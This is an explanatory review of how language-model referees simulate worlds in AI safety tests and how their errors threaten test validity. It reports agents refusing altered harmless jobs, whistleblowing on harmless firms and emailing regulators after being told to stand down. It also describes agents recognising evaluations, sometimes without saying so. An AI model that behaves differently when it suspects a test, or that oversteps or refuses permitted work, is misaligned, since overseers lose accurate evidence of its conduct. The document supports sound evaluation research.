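# Validity of safety evaluations in which a language model adjudicates the simulated world

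## How a language model referees a test, and what it means for the test to be valid

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, send email, run code or spend money as it works through a task in many steps. Before developers release a new agent, they test how it behaves. Part of that testing concerns safety, such as whether the agent deceives its users or sabotages the work they give it. In many tests, a second language model simulates the agent's world, making it up as the test runs. It writes the incoming emails, the contents of the files and the replies of colleagues and customers, and it determines whether each action the agent attempts succeeds.

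This second model is the referee, and the model being examined is the tested agent. Researchers also call the referee an auditor, an evaluator, a simulator, a game master or an adjudicator. A ruling is the referee's decision about what one action achieves. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, note that developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. They also identify the assumption behind these tests, that the tested agent behaves in the simulated scenario as it would in a real one. A test is valid to the extent that its results support the conclusions people draw from them.

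### One turn of a refereed test

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has all the usual parts. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short plain-language description of the situation and the behaviour to look for. The referee reads the instruction and plans a scenario. It then writes a system prompt describing the agent's identity and workplace, invents tools for the agent and sends an opening message, after which the test runs in turns.

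Suppose the seed specifies an accounts clerk who comes across fraud. The agent first issues a command to open a file of supplier payments. The file does not exist, so the referee decides what the command does. It might decide that the file opens and lists forty payments, three of them to a company that belongs to the finance director. It reports this in the format that a real file system would use, and the agent sees only that text. Every later ruling should be consistent with those three payments. The referee then writes an email in which the finance director asks for the monthly summary by noon, and the agent reads it and acts again.

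*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes this exchange as two functions. Let S₀ be the opening situation, Aₙ the agent's nth action and Sₙ the simulated world's response. The agent produces Aₙ from the history S₀, A₁, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, and the simulated world produces Sₙ from the same history plus Aₙ. The referee's inputs therefore include its own earlier answers. In the simplest design there is no other store of facts, so a payment that the referee drops from its description no longer exists in the simulated world.

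When the run ends, a grader reads the whole record and scores it. In Petri the grader is another language model, with a rubric for behaviors such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One model can both referee and grade, but mistakes in the two jobs have different effects. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models working as research assistants inside a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.) The grader flagged some runs as sabotage. People reread a subset of those records and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the agent had given reasonable grounds for a second-best choice. A second reader can correct a grader's mistake because grading leaves the record intact. A referee's mistake becomes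 part of the record, and nobody can work out from the transcript what a real payments system would have returned or what the agent would have done next.

The referee in Petri can also roll the conversation back and try another approach, and it often does so when the agent refuses or says it may be in a test. One run can then have several branches, and the measured rate of a behaviour depends on which branches the evaluators count. Souly and colleagues therefore report three rates: one for the last branch only, one for whether the behaviour appears in any branch, and one averaged over branches.

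### Why evaluators use a model as referee

The most obvious reason to simulate a test's world with a language model is that it saves labour. To build a test by hand, researchers have to construct the tools, write the emails and documents, run the agent and read the output. Anthropic estimates that testing a new hypothesis with Petri takes minutes of hands-on effort. This lets researchers cover more scenarios. Anthropic's pilot tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, and the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170. The simulating model can also respond to actions that nobody foresaw, which matters when the test is meant to show what an agent will think of doing. Simulation also lets researchers test for behaviour that would be too risky to test for in real systems, such as an agent sabotaging an AI company's safety research.

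The alternative is a programmed environment. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars, messages and unit conversion. Ordinary code parses each command, checks it, looks up the names in it and returns a result or an error message. The same command in the same state always gets the same answer. But the office contains only what its designers put there, so an agent can't, for example, walk down the corridor and ask someone.

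A model referee has neither the limits nor the guarantees of real software. Measurements so far suggest that such models often fail to match real software's behavior. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, and the best correctly predicted the outcome of a single action on 49.57% of items, though the items were designed to be hard to guess. In some designs, a program keeps a ledger of money, files or positions, and the model supplies everything else.

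### How much freedom the referee has

War gamers describe how a referee makes rulings with terms inherited from the nineteenth-century Prussian army. In rigid adjudication, rules fix every ruling. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give a starting point that the referee may adjust. In free adjudication, the referee decides by judgement. If the tested agent tries to guess a password, a rigid referee compares the guess with the actual password. A semi-rigid referee might start from a table that gives a guess a 5% chance, and raise that figure because the agent knows the user's birthday. A free referee judges what would probably happen.

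Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, applies these terms to AI evaluation and considers the common set-up, in which the prompt contains a rubric and the model chooses a score, closest to free adjudication. Petri's invented tool results are also free rulings. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, blames unreliable war games partly on the belief that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when in fact they are "dominant players". If the same is true in AI evaluation, the result of a refereed test depends on both the agent and the referee, and evaluators have to work to separate their effects.

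### Reliability and three kinds of validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated on the same material. Epstein had two models rule again on 378 actions from a refereed crisis exercise, with every die roll the same as before. The second run changed the outcome of 3 to 6% of the actions under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16% under free adjudication. Epstein calls this share the noise floor. If the difference between two agents is no larger than the noise floor, it may be due entirely to the referee's inconsistency.

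A referee can be consistent and still be wrong. In its survey of evaluation failures, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability necessary but insufficient for validity. Caban (2026) illustrates this in *Measurement Without Validity* with a panel of graders who agree perfectly about records from a distorted simulation, so their shared judgments reflect the distortion.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found problems with construct validity in how they define what they measure, choose tasks and keep score. In Anthropic's work on whistleblowing, the referee placed agents in fictional firms, gave them routine jobs and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some agents reported the firm even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such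 as putting sugar in candy or clean water in the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the agents were following narrative patterns more than consistently trying to prevent harm. If so, the number of reports partly measures how readily a model completes a story about a whistleblower, which is not what the score's label suggests.

A test has internal validity if its result comes from the agent and the factor under study, rather than from some other feature of the test. Souly and colleagues gave their agents ordinary research jobs, such as improving a model's mathematics, as a comparison for the sensitive ones. The referee was instructed to look for misconduct, and it sometimes changed a harmless job into an objectionable one. For example, it turned improving mathematics into teaching models to solve pupils' homework without explaining anything. Agents sometimes refused these altered jobs, and anyone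 who hadn't read the transcripts would have mistaken the refusals for a trait of the agents. When the team toned down the instructions, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, so the referee's search for misconduct cannot have been the only cause.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape research collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace went through hours of video and saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped for. The paper calls for control conditions, which are easy to add to a refereed test. Evaluators can run the same scenario with the suspected cue removed and see whether the behaviour goes away.

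Most readers of a system card probably think of validity as predictive validity, which Caban defines as whether the score predicts performance in real deployment. The direct way to check this is to compare results from a refereed test with results from the real setting. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how customer-service agents performed with customers played by language models and with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made the agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. The simulated users offered more information at the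 start and pushed back less when things went wrong, so an agent's success with them may not predict its success with people.

### When the agent can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness means that the tested agent recognizes it is in a test, whether or not it says so. This threatens every kind of validity above, because an agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently in real use.

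Souly and colleagues separate two sources of an agent's suspicion that it is being tested. The environment may look fake, with suspiciously convenient tools or file contents that no real system would return. Or the task may give the test away, since few real users ask an agent to retrain its own replacement. A better referee can fix the environment but can do little about the task. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not invalidate the test, because if the same tasks come up in real use, they will arouse the same suspicion there, and the agent's behaviour in the test will still be a fair sample of how it behaves in real use.

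Evaluators can measure an agent's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions, unprompted, that this might be a test, or by showing it a record and asking. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the unprompted count as a lower bound on awareness and the answer to a direct question as something closer to an upper bound. The two can move in opposite directions. AISI figures quoted in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) show that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an evaluator who counted only those would have concluded that awareness was falling. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from real ones well above chance in all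 six. This does not establish that the models act on the difference, and agents that do mention a test often carry on with the task anyway.

### What people conclude from a refereed test

The easiest conclusion to support is that a behaviour can occur. One clear record is enough, provided a person has checked the grader's reading of it. Anthropic treats individual positive findings as informative whatever the summary scores are, which seems right because the agent did respond to that text in that way, even though the referee's world may be implausible. The record doesn't establish why the agent responded as it did, and if the agent thought it was playing a game, the record is evidence only of how it behaves in games.

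Evaluators also want to say that one agent shows a behaviour more than another. That comparison requires the referee to put both agents in a suitable mix of situations and to treat them alike, which is hard when it improvises its replies to each.

A claim about how often the behaviour will occur in use needs the most evidence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that ordinary safety tests reveal little about frequency because they cover too few uses, evaluators deliberately pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, and models can recognise that they are being tested. They also score the direction of a change separately from its rate, since a forecast can correctly predict that a behaviour will become more common but be badly wrong about how common. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level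 Evaluation Alone* (2026) goes further, arguing that claims about deployed behaviour need evidence from deployment because that behaviour depends on the surrounding software, the users and the oversight as well as on the model.

An invented example shows how a test can misjudge both an agent's rate of misconduct and how two agents compare, even when every ruling is correct. An agent is cornered when it can reach its goal only by misconduct. Agent A misbehaves 30% of the time when cornered and never otherwise. Agent B misbehaves 10% of the time, whether cornered or not. Agents are cornered in 2% of cases in real work but 40% in the test, because the referee tends to create dramatic situations. An agent's overall rate is the share of cornered cases times its rate in them, plus the share of other cases times its rate in those.

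| Invented agent | Rate when cornered | Rate otherwise | Rate in the test (40% cornered) | Rate in use (2% cornered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | 12% | 0.6% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The test overstates A's misconduct twentyfold and ranks A as the worse agent, although B misbehaves almost seventeen times as often in real use. This wrong ranking appears whenever the referee corners agents in more than a third of its runs. A perfectly reliable referee would produce the same 12% and 10% on every repetition, so consistent results don't reveal the error. The test does correctly show that A can misbehave and that A is worse than B when cornered. Evaluators who record which runs cornered the agent can also correct the rate by weighting those runs at 2%, their share in real use, instead of 40%, their share in the test. This requires knowing the 2% figure, and the situations in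 which the referee corners agents must resemble real ones.

Ahlqvist and colleagues made Petri's scenarios more realistic by having the referee draft and revise each of its moves. Misconduct scores rose for three of the four models tested and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score had come from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and could not reach a human. The more realistic scenarios never combined these three conditions.

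### How wrong rulings add up

Mistaken rulings are a separate source of error, and they accumulate over a run. Suppose each ruling independently has a 95% chance of being right. A 30-turn run then has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance of containing no errors, and the average run contains 1.5 wrong rulings. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) makes the same calculation with GPT-4's measured accuracy of 59.9% per step, which leaves fewer than 1% of ten-step runs correct throughout. The 95% figure is an assumption, and going by the GlobeBench result, it would be too high for hard items.

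The referee's rulings are probably not independent. The referee reads its own earlier output, so one invented fact tends to lead to others. Some runs are also likely to be harder than others, so errors probably cluster in long or tangled runs. An average accuracy of 95% per ruling could mean that 5% of runs are wrong from start to finish and the rest have no errors, or that errors are spread evenly and every run contains at least one. The calculation also counts a misspelt name and a bank transfer that never happened as one error each.

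Caban applies similar arithmetic to whole stages of an evaluation. A test that loses 30% of its valid signal in task writing, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the grading keeps at most 42% of it. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and adds that it gives too high a figure for tests whose stages all run on one company's models, because those models share biases.

A simulator can be accurate at each step and still rank agents in the wrong order. Li and colleagues ran seven agents in SciWorld, a text environment of science tasks, and in a simulation of it by a small model trained on records of the original. The simulation matched the original on 98.6% of individual steps. Over whole tasks, however, GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 36.8% of real runs and 50.0% of simulated ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 56.0% and 39.5%, so the simulation reversed their order. When the researchers replayed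 the actions from the simulated runs in the real environment, the success rates were 36.6% for GPT-4-turbo and 45.6% for Gemini, which restored the correct order and showed that some of GPT-4-turbo's simulated successes were really failures. Averaged over all seven agents, success was 42.1% in the simulation and 45.4% in the real environment, so a check on the average would have revealed very little. A second simulation, equally accurate per step but built on a different model, kept the two agents in the correct order. These tests measured competence rather than misconduct, but the mechanism does not depend on which is measured.

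## Can a model keep track of the world it simulates? The EnvSimBench tests

The simulators that Li and colleagues tested in SciWorld had been trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs of that one world. The referee in a safety test is usually a general-purpose model without such training, and it has to track who can open which folder, how much money is left and which emails have been sent. State drift is the gradual loss or alteration of such facts after earlier turns have established them. A referee can cause it by forgetting an earlier turn, or by misjudging what the latest action changed and carrying the mistake forward. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models misjudge what an action changes, in a set-up where they don't have to remember anything.

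### What each item asks

The benchmark has 400 items from 167 small programs, each imitating a business system such as a fund manager's records or a login service. To collect the items, the researchers let an agent use the programs for up to 30 steps each. They saved every tool call, the program's reply, and the program's complete state before and after the call. The correct answers therefore come from running code, and no person or model had to judge them.

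For each item, a model receives the current state s, the tool call a and the tool's source code. It must write the reply the tool would return and list every change to the state. A scoring program applies the listed changes to s and compares the result with the real new state s′. Feedback match is the share of items on which the model's reply is identical to the real one. Configuration match is the share on which the resulting state is identical to s′.

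In one item, a login service checks a one-time passcode, returns a message and updates five fields, including a flag for successful verification, the time and a mark that the code has been used. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 all wrote exactly the right message and got three of the fields right. They missed the verification flag and the time, so the simulated service's records don't show that the user is verified. Each model scored a feedback match but no configuration match.

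### Results for seven models

When an action changed nothing, because it failed or only looked something up, all seven models left the state unchanged at least 99% of the time. When an action did change something, configuration match ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 23% for Qwen3.5. The table gives the range across the seven models by number of changes. The table also includes a larger set that Liu and colleagues built afterwards, with 100 items for each number of changes.

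| Changes made by the action | Configuration match, original 400 items | Configuration match, larger set of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 1–9% |

Liu and colleagues call this fall the state-change cliff. The number of changes explains only part of it. One call in the benchmark makes ten changes by blocking ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, and nearly every model got it right because all ten changes follow one pattern. The passcode check makes only five changes, but they are of different kinds, and all seven models failed it.

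The individual errors are more informative than the averages. In one item, an agent submitted three wildlife sightings, which the real program accepts. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, but they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, even though the latitudes were valid. In another item, the agent requested an analysis of Toyota's shares, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also added a full analysis of Sony's. Models were especially bad at side effects. When an action should have created a new record, such as a log entry for returned equipment, the failed answers left it out 68 to 79% of the time.

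### Wrong states behind correct replies

The tested agent sees only the reply, so it can't detect a wrong state when the reply is correct. Among items with three or more changes, Liu and colleagues report that 50 to 64% of wrong states came with an exactly correct reply for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their breakdown by number of changes implies higher figures for some models, including at least 75% for GLM-5. The error surfaces only if a later action depends on the missing fact, and by then the agent may have taken several steps that were reasonable given the replies it had read.

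Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had far fewer cases in which the reply was correct but the state was wrong, mainly because they often returned the bare message without the real tool's structured wrapper. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may be safer as simulators because a mismatched reply can serve as a warning, but this seems doubtful. On calls that should fail, Claude's states were right every time but its replies matched only 15% of the time, so 85% of these calls would have raised a false warning.

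A model that grades the simulation from its transcript can't see errors that are hidden from the agent. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) used a model with 8 billion parameters to simulate tools from EnvScaler, the collection that also supplied EnvSimBench's programs. A judge model read 100 complete records and gave the tool simulation 4.82 out of 5, and internal consistency 4.72. The simulator was not one of Liu and colleagues' seven, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a simulation can score high for plausibility even when its state is wrong most of the time. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a stricter grading scheme, in which the judge compares each simulated reply with the real tool's reply and checks details such as whether counters advance. Even this judge can catch a hidden error only once a reply depends on it.

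### How well the finding holds up

The researchers switched off reasoning mode, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, for the main runs. An appendix repeats the test with reasoning on. This helped the weakest model but made little difference to the others, even though reasoning seems important for a task that amounts to tracing code without running it. With reasoning on, configuration match on state-changing items was 19 to 24.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained most, rising from 10 to 19%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%.

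The objection to exact matching is stronger. Some fields hold values that nobody could predict from the code, such as the time the program ran. In the passcode item, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields and failed because its time was 34 seconds out, which would hardly matter in a test of an agent's behaviour. Such fields appear in 23 to 28% of the failures with three or more changes. GPT-5.4 got 48 of the 250 items in that range right, or 19%. If every failure involving such a field had been otherwise correct, ignoring those fields would raise its score to about 42%. The true figure must be lower, because many of those answers had other mistakes. In the passcode item, for instance, GPT-5.4 listed no changes.

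The scoring is also all-or-nothing, which accounts for part of the cliff. In the larger set, GPT-5.4 was right on 65% of items with one change. If it had a 65% chance of getting each change right independently, it would be right on 42% of items with two changes, 27% with three, 18% with four and 12% with five. Its actual scores were 37%, 23%, 13% and 6%, which looks more like a gradual decline than a cliff. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores fell much faster. It was right on 81% of items with one change, so the same calculation gives 35% for items with five, but it scored 5%.

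Some groups in the original set are very small. Only 20 items test failed calls, and the 50 items with seven to twelve changes include groups as small as four. GLM-5 scored 28% on those 50 items but about 7% in the larger set. The scores at five changes are more reliable, since every model scored 6% or below in both sets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even groups of equal size don't separate the effect of the number of changes from the effects of the kind of change, the tool's logic or the unpredictable values.

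### From a single step to a whole run

EnvSimBench gives the model the correct state with every item, so it measures the errors that start drift but not drift itself. The GlobeBench test is closer to a referee's real position because Saban and colleagues gave each model only the history of a run and asked for the environment's next response. They also used newer models and switched reasoning on. Average success was 42.3% when the deciding event was within the last 40 turns and 11.4% when it was further back.

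One of their items shows how a model can lose track of a value over a long history. Whether a request is allowed depends on a number that the run sets or changes 49 times over 720 turns and never displays. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262 and applied all the rules correctly to that figure, so it refused a request it should have allowed.

Distance alone may not explain why these items are hard. Most of the distant ones are long audits in which a single wrong value fails the whole answer. When Saban and colleagues compared near and distant items built from the same template, the gap disappeared, though nearly all the distant items in that comparison were within about 300 turns. GlobeBench also gives the model an accurate history, which a referee no longer has after it makes a mistake.

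*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whole tasks in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. An agent completed 93% of the tasks in the real game and 97% in a version simulated by a prompted model. The researchers then replayed the actions from the simulated runs in the real game, and 3% succeeded. In one run the agent typed a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The real game would have done nothing, but the simulator reported that the object was in place and treated it as there for the rest of the run. An unsupported command at the last step makes an otherwise correct run fail, so the 3% may exaggerate how badly the simulator tracked the house. In SciWorld, the success rate fell from 92.5% to 45% on replay.

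### What has changed since 2024

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* made the first measurement of this kind, using 31 text games about everyday science. GPT-4's best score on steps that changed something was 59.9%. It did better on the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on (77.1% at best), than on changes that followed without further action, such as the cup in the sink filling up (49.7% at best). It did worst when working out the new value required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. Four of the paper's authors tried a sample from the five games that GPT-4 found hardest and averaged 80%, compared with GPT-4's 49%.

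The 59.9% score and EnvSimBench's 23% aren't directly comparable, because the later test uses business software with large nested records, and half its items involve three to six changes. Models have improved a good deal, and in GlobeBench GPT-6 Astra scores well ahead of every other model. But models still do worse on steps that change something than on steps that don't, and training does not remove the gap. *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on the 2024 games, and the model reached 83.7% where nothing changed and 33.8% where something did.

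What is new is the method of checking, since researchers now replay whole runs in the original environment instead of extrapolating from single steps.

### What this implies for safety tests

Liu and colleagues were concerned with training, where an agent learns the wrong lessons from a faulty world. They did not run safety tests, so applying their results to such tests is an inference, but the kinds of error they found could distort a safety test. A referee that rejects a legitimate action for a spurious reason removes an honest option, and may leave the agent with none when the scenario was not designed to do so. A referee that omits log entries spoils a test of whether the agent tampers with logs. Suppose an agent revokes a contractor's access and the tool confirms it, but the referee fails to keep track of the change. If the contractor downloads a file ten turns later, the agent's truthful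 report that it revoked access will look like a lie to the grader.

The EnvSimBench percentages may not apply to safety evaluations. When the referee model invents a tool during the test, it has no real program to reproduce, so its outputs only need to be consistent with its earlier ones. Many of an agent's actions also only read files or messages, and the models in EnvSimBench almost never corrupted the state on steps that change nothing.

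Some evidence comes from ToolEmu, a safety test in which a language model simulates the tools. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) says these tools include bank transfers, patient records and smart locks, and that the emulator can deliberately set up situations in which agents are likely to fail. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified held up as real-world risks. It is unclear from this figure how many of the rest came from errors in the simulated state.

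### Giving the referee an explicit state

Language models still make errors in simulating a world when they are given its current state at every step, which is the simplest remedy for losing track of it. EnvSimBench already supplies the state this way, so its scores measure the errors that remain. Models sometimes ignore the state in the prompt. In one item, the prompt listed a task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete it, saying it was already complete.

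Long and colleagues go further and have a program store the state of the simulated world. The model proposes a reply and a list of changes to that state. The program tests the changes on a copy, using rules drawn from earlier recordings, and then accepts or rejects them. In ALFWorld, success in the simulation fell from 97 to 88% because the simulator now rejected commands that the game would reject. Success on replay rose from 3 to 85%. The improvement in SciWorld was smaller, from 45 to 60%, compared with 85% for the agent in the real environment.

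In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a looser arrangement, in which a helper model updates a short written summary of the state after each tool call. They tested it indirectly, by asking a judge model whether an agent had completed its task. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with both. The loss is modest, but the test measures only whether the simulation preserves the overall verdict on a task, which is much easier than getting every field right.

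### Training a small specialised model

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples from programs outside the benchmark. Its overall configuration match was 45.3%, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models, at a small fraction of the cost. The advantage came from items with one to four changes. At five changes it scored 2%, showing the same sharp drop as the large models.

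Specialising in a single world works much better. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 40,000 recorded runs of ALFWorld. The models predicted over 99% of single steps exactly, compared with 77% for the best prompted model. On average, agents' success on replay was 96 to 98% of their success in the real game. The approach worked less well on WebShop, an imitation online shop with open-ended searches, where accuracy per step was 77 to 79%. Simulators trained to cover many kinds of environment showed no such advantage in GlobeBench, where the two tested came 15th and 19th of 20. Patronus AI, which created the benchmark, makes the one that came 19th.

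A safety evaluator could use a specialised simulator where an ordinary system has left plenty of records. But records are scarce for the unusual situations that safety tests tend to cover, which limits the use of this remedy.

### Writing the tools as code

A language model can also write the simulated tools as a program before the test starts, so that code determines the outcomes during the run. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* for applications such as Slack, Instagram and the workplace app Lark, which are hard to test openly because they require personal accounts. They called the real tools from test accounts, first with valid requests and then with requests designed to fail in various ways, because documentation often omits the errors. A model then wrote Python code to reproduce the recorded behaviour. The simulated tools read and change a structured file of users,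 messages and calendar events.

To check fidelity, the researchers took 50 real calls to Lark, half successful and half not, and ran the simulation from the same starting state as each call. The code matched the real tool on success or failure in 47 cases (94%). A simulation based on the documentation alone matched in 29 (58%) and wrongly rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls. The wording of the code's replies was also much closer to the original. The test used only 50 calls from one application, and the 94% has an uncertainty range of roughly 84 to 98%. The comparison covers the replies but not the state each call leaves behind, so it is closer to feedback match than to configuration match. However, a mistake in code recurs in the same form every time, and somebody can find and fix it.

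*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety testing. A model writes the scenarios and tools in advance, and during the test a program runs the tools and records each change of state and each forbidden call. In one scenario, the agent handles a building permit. The summary lists every inspection as passed, but the source records show a fire inspection still pending. A simulated user presses for approval, and when the agent moves the permit to final closeout, the program logs a forbidden action. A language model still plays the user and grades the record, but the program keeps track of the permit's status, so the test doesn't rely on a model to remember it. Other evaluators divide the work between program and model differently, keeping a ledger of money and stock in a simulated business or giving the simulating model real files and logs to consult. But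 when code decides the result of each action, an action that nobody foresaw gets only an error message, even if it is the behaviour the evaluators most wanted to see.

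## Game masters in social simulations: Concordia and SOTOPIA

Social situations are hard to write as code because people can say or try almost anything. Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released in 2023, uses a language model to simulate most of the world and keeps only chosen quantities, such as money or votes, in code. Its developers call this model the game master, after the player in Dungeons & Dragons and similar games who describes the world and tells the other players what their actions achieve. In SOTOPIA, a test of social skill from Carnegie Mellon University, two agents talk without a game master, and a model scores them afterwards. Researchers built both systems to study social behaviour, but safety tests also often include simulated colleagues and customers, and many of the same problems arise there.

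### One action in Concordia

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes a library in which each agent states in plain language what it attempts to do, and the game master decides what happens as a result. One of the library's examples is a market for magic beans. Suppose Alice has three coins there and Bob has beans to sell.

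The game master first updates its account of the world and tells Alice what she can see. Alice's model reads this along with her stored memories and answers that she would try to buy Bob's beans for two coins. The game master then describes the current state of the world, including the coin balances, reasons about the likely outcome of the attempt, and writes an event statement, such as that Bob takes the coins and hands over the beans. Python code then reduces Alice's balance to one coin, and the game master informs anyone who would have noticed the sale. If Alice had offered five coins, a check on her balance could have blocked the purchase.

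In slightly simplified notation, the event e is sampled from p(e | z, a), where z is the description of the world and a is the attempted action, so the same attempt in the same situation may turn out differently next time. The code protects Alice's balance from state drift, but its only information about the sale comes from the event statement. If the game master wrongly rules that Bob sold his beans, the ledger will record a sale that should not have happened. The basic procedure also lets the game master write that Bob agreed without querying Bob's model. A designer can avoid this by moving Alice and Bob into a separate conversation scene, where each character's own model generates that character's lines.

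### What the Concordia contest measured

Twenty-five teams entered agents in a 2024 contest that tested how well the agents cooperate with strangers. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe its five settings in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In some runs, copies of the entrant's agent made up most of the group, and in others the agent was a newcomer among the organisers' characters.

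Each setting had its own scoring model, which scored every agent based on the outcomes the game master had produced. The organisers rescaled these scores so that 0 was the lowest theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426, and only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

An agent's score therefore depends on both the game master, which decides what the agent's attempted action achieved, and the scoring model, which rates that outcome. The scenarios limit the game master's discretion somewhat, because their designers classified the possible strategies as cooperative or uncooperative in advance. For example, a worker's decision to strike leaves little to interpret. The game master probably matters more when an agent attempts something less definite, or when other characters' reactions depend on what the game master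 tells them they have seen.

The organisers ran the contest on one model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the game master did not vary. They list the use of a single model among the contest's limitations. They did vary the agents' partners. When the finalists played one another, the agent that had led the first round came last of six by Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) and finished below the baseline it had previously beaten. Other ranking methods put it fourth. If new partners can change the order this much, a new game master might too. In a survey afterwards, entrants complained that changes to the evaluation model partway through had disrupted their baselines, but Smith and colleagues give no measurement of the effect.

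Smith and colleagues also estimated which abilities explained the scores, and persuasion was the main one that separated the best agents from the baseline. They designed the scenarios to reward agents that persuade other characters. But an agent that writes persuasively may also sway the game master or the scoring model, and the contest could not separate the two effects.

### SOTOPIA and its grader

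*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives pairs of agents a shared situation and private goals. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer is told to pay $80 and the seller to get $90, and neither can see the other's instructions. Agents take turns to speak, gesture, act or leave, for at most 20 turns. There are 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and each character has a personality, an occupation and a secret.

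GPT-4 then scores each agent on seven dimensions. To check these scores, the researchers had people rate 200 episodes on the same scales. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Dimension | Scale | Correlation, characters played by models | Correlation, characters played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
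| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | not given |

The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how high these correlations could be. Even so, GPT-4 seems a reasonable substitute for people in judging whether an agent achieved its goal. It is a poor substitute in judging secrets and social rules, the dimensions closest to what a safety test measures, and it often scored both higher than people did. The correlations on these two dimensions may be low partly because violations were rare. All four models tested averaged between −0.14 and −0.07 on these scales, which run down to −10, so the scores varied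 little. A proper check would need many episodes in which agents leak secrets or break rules.

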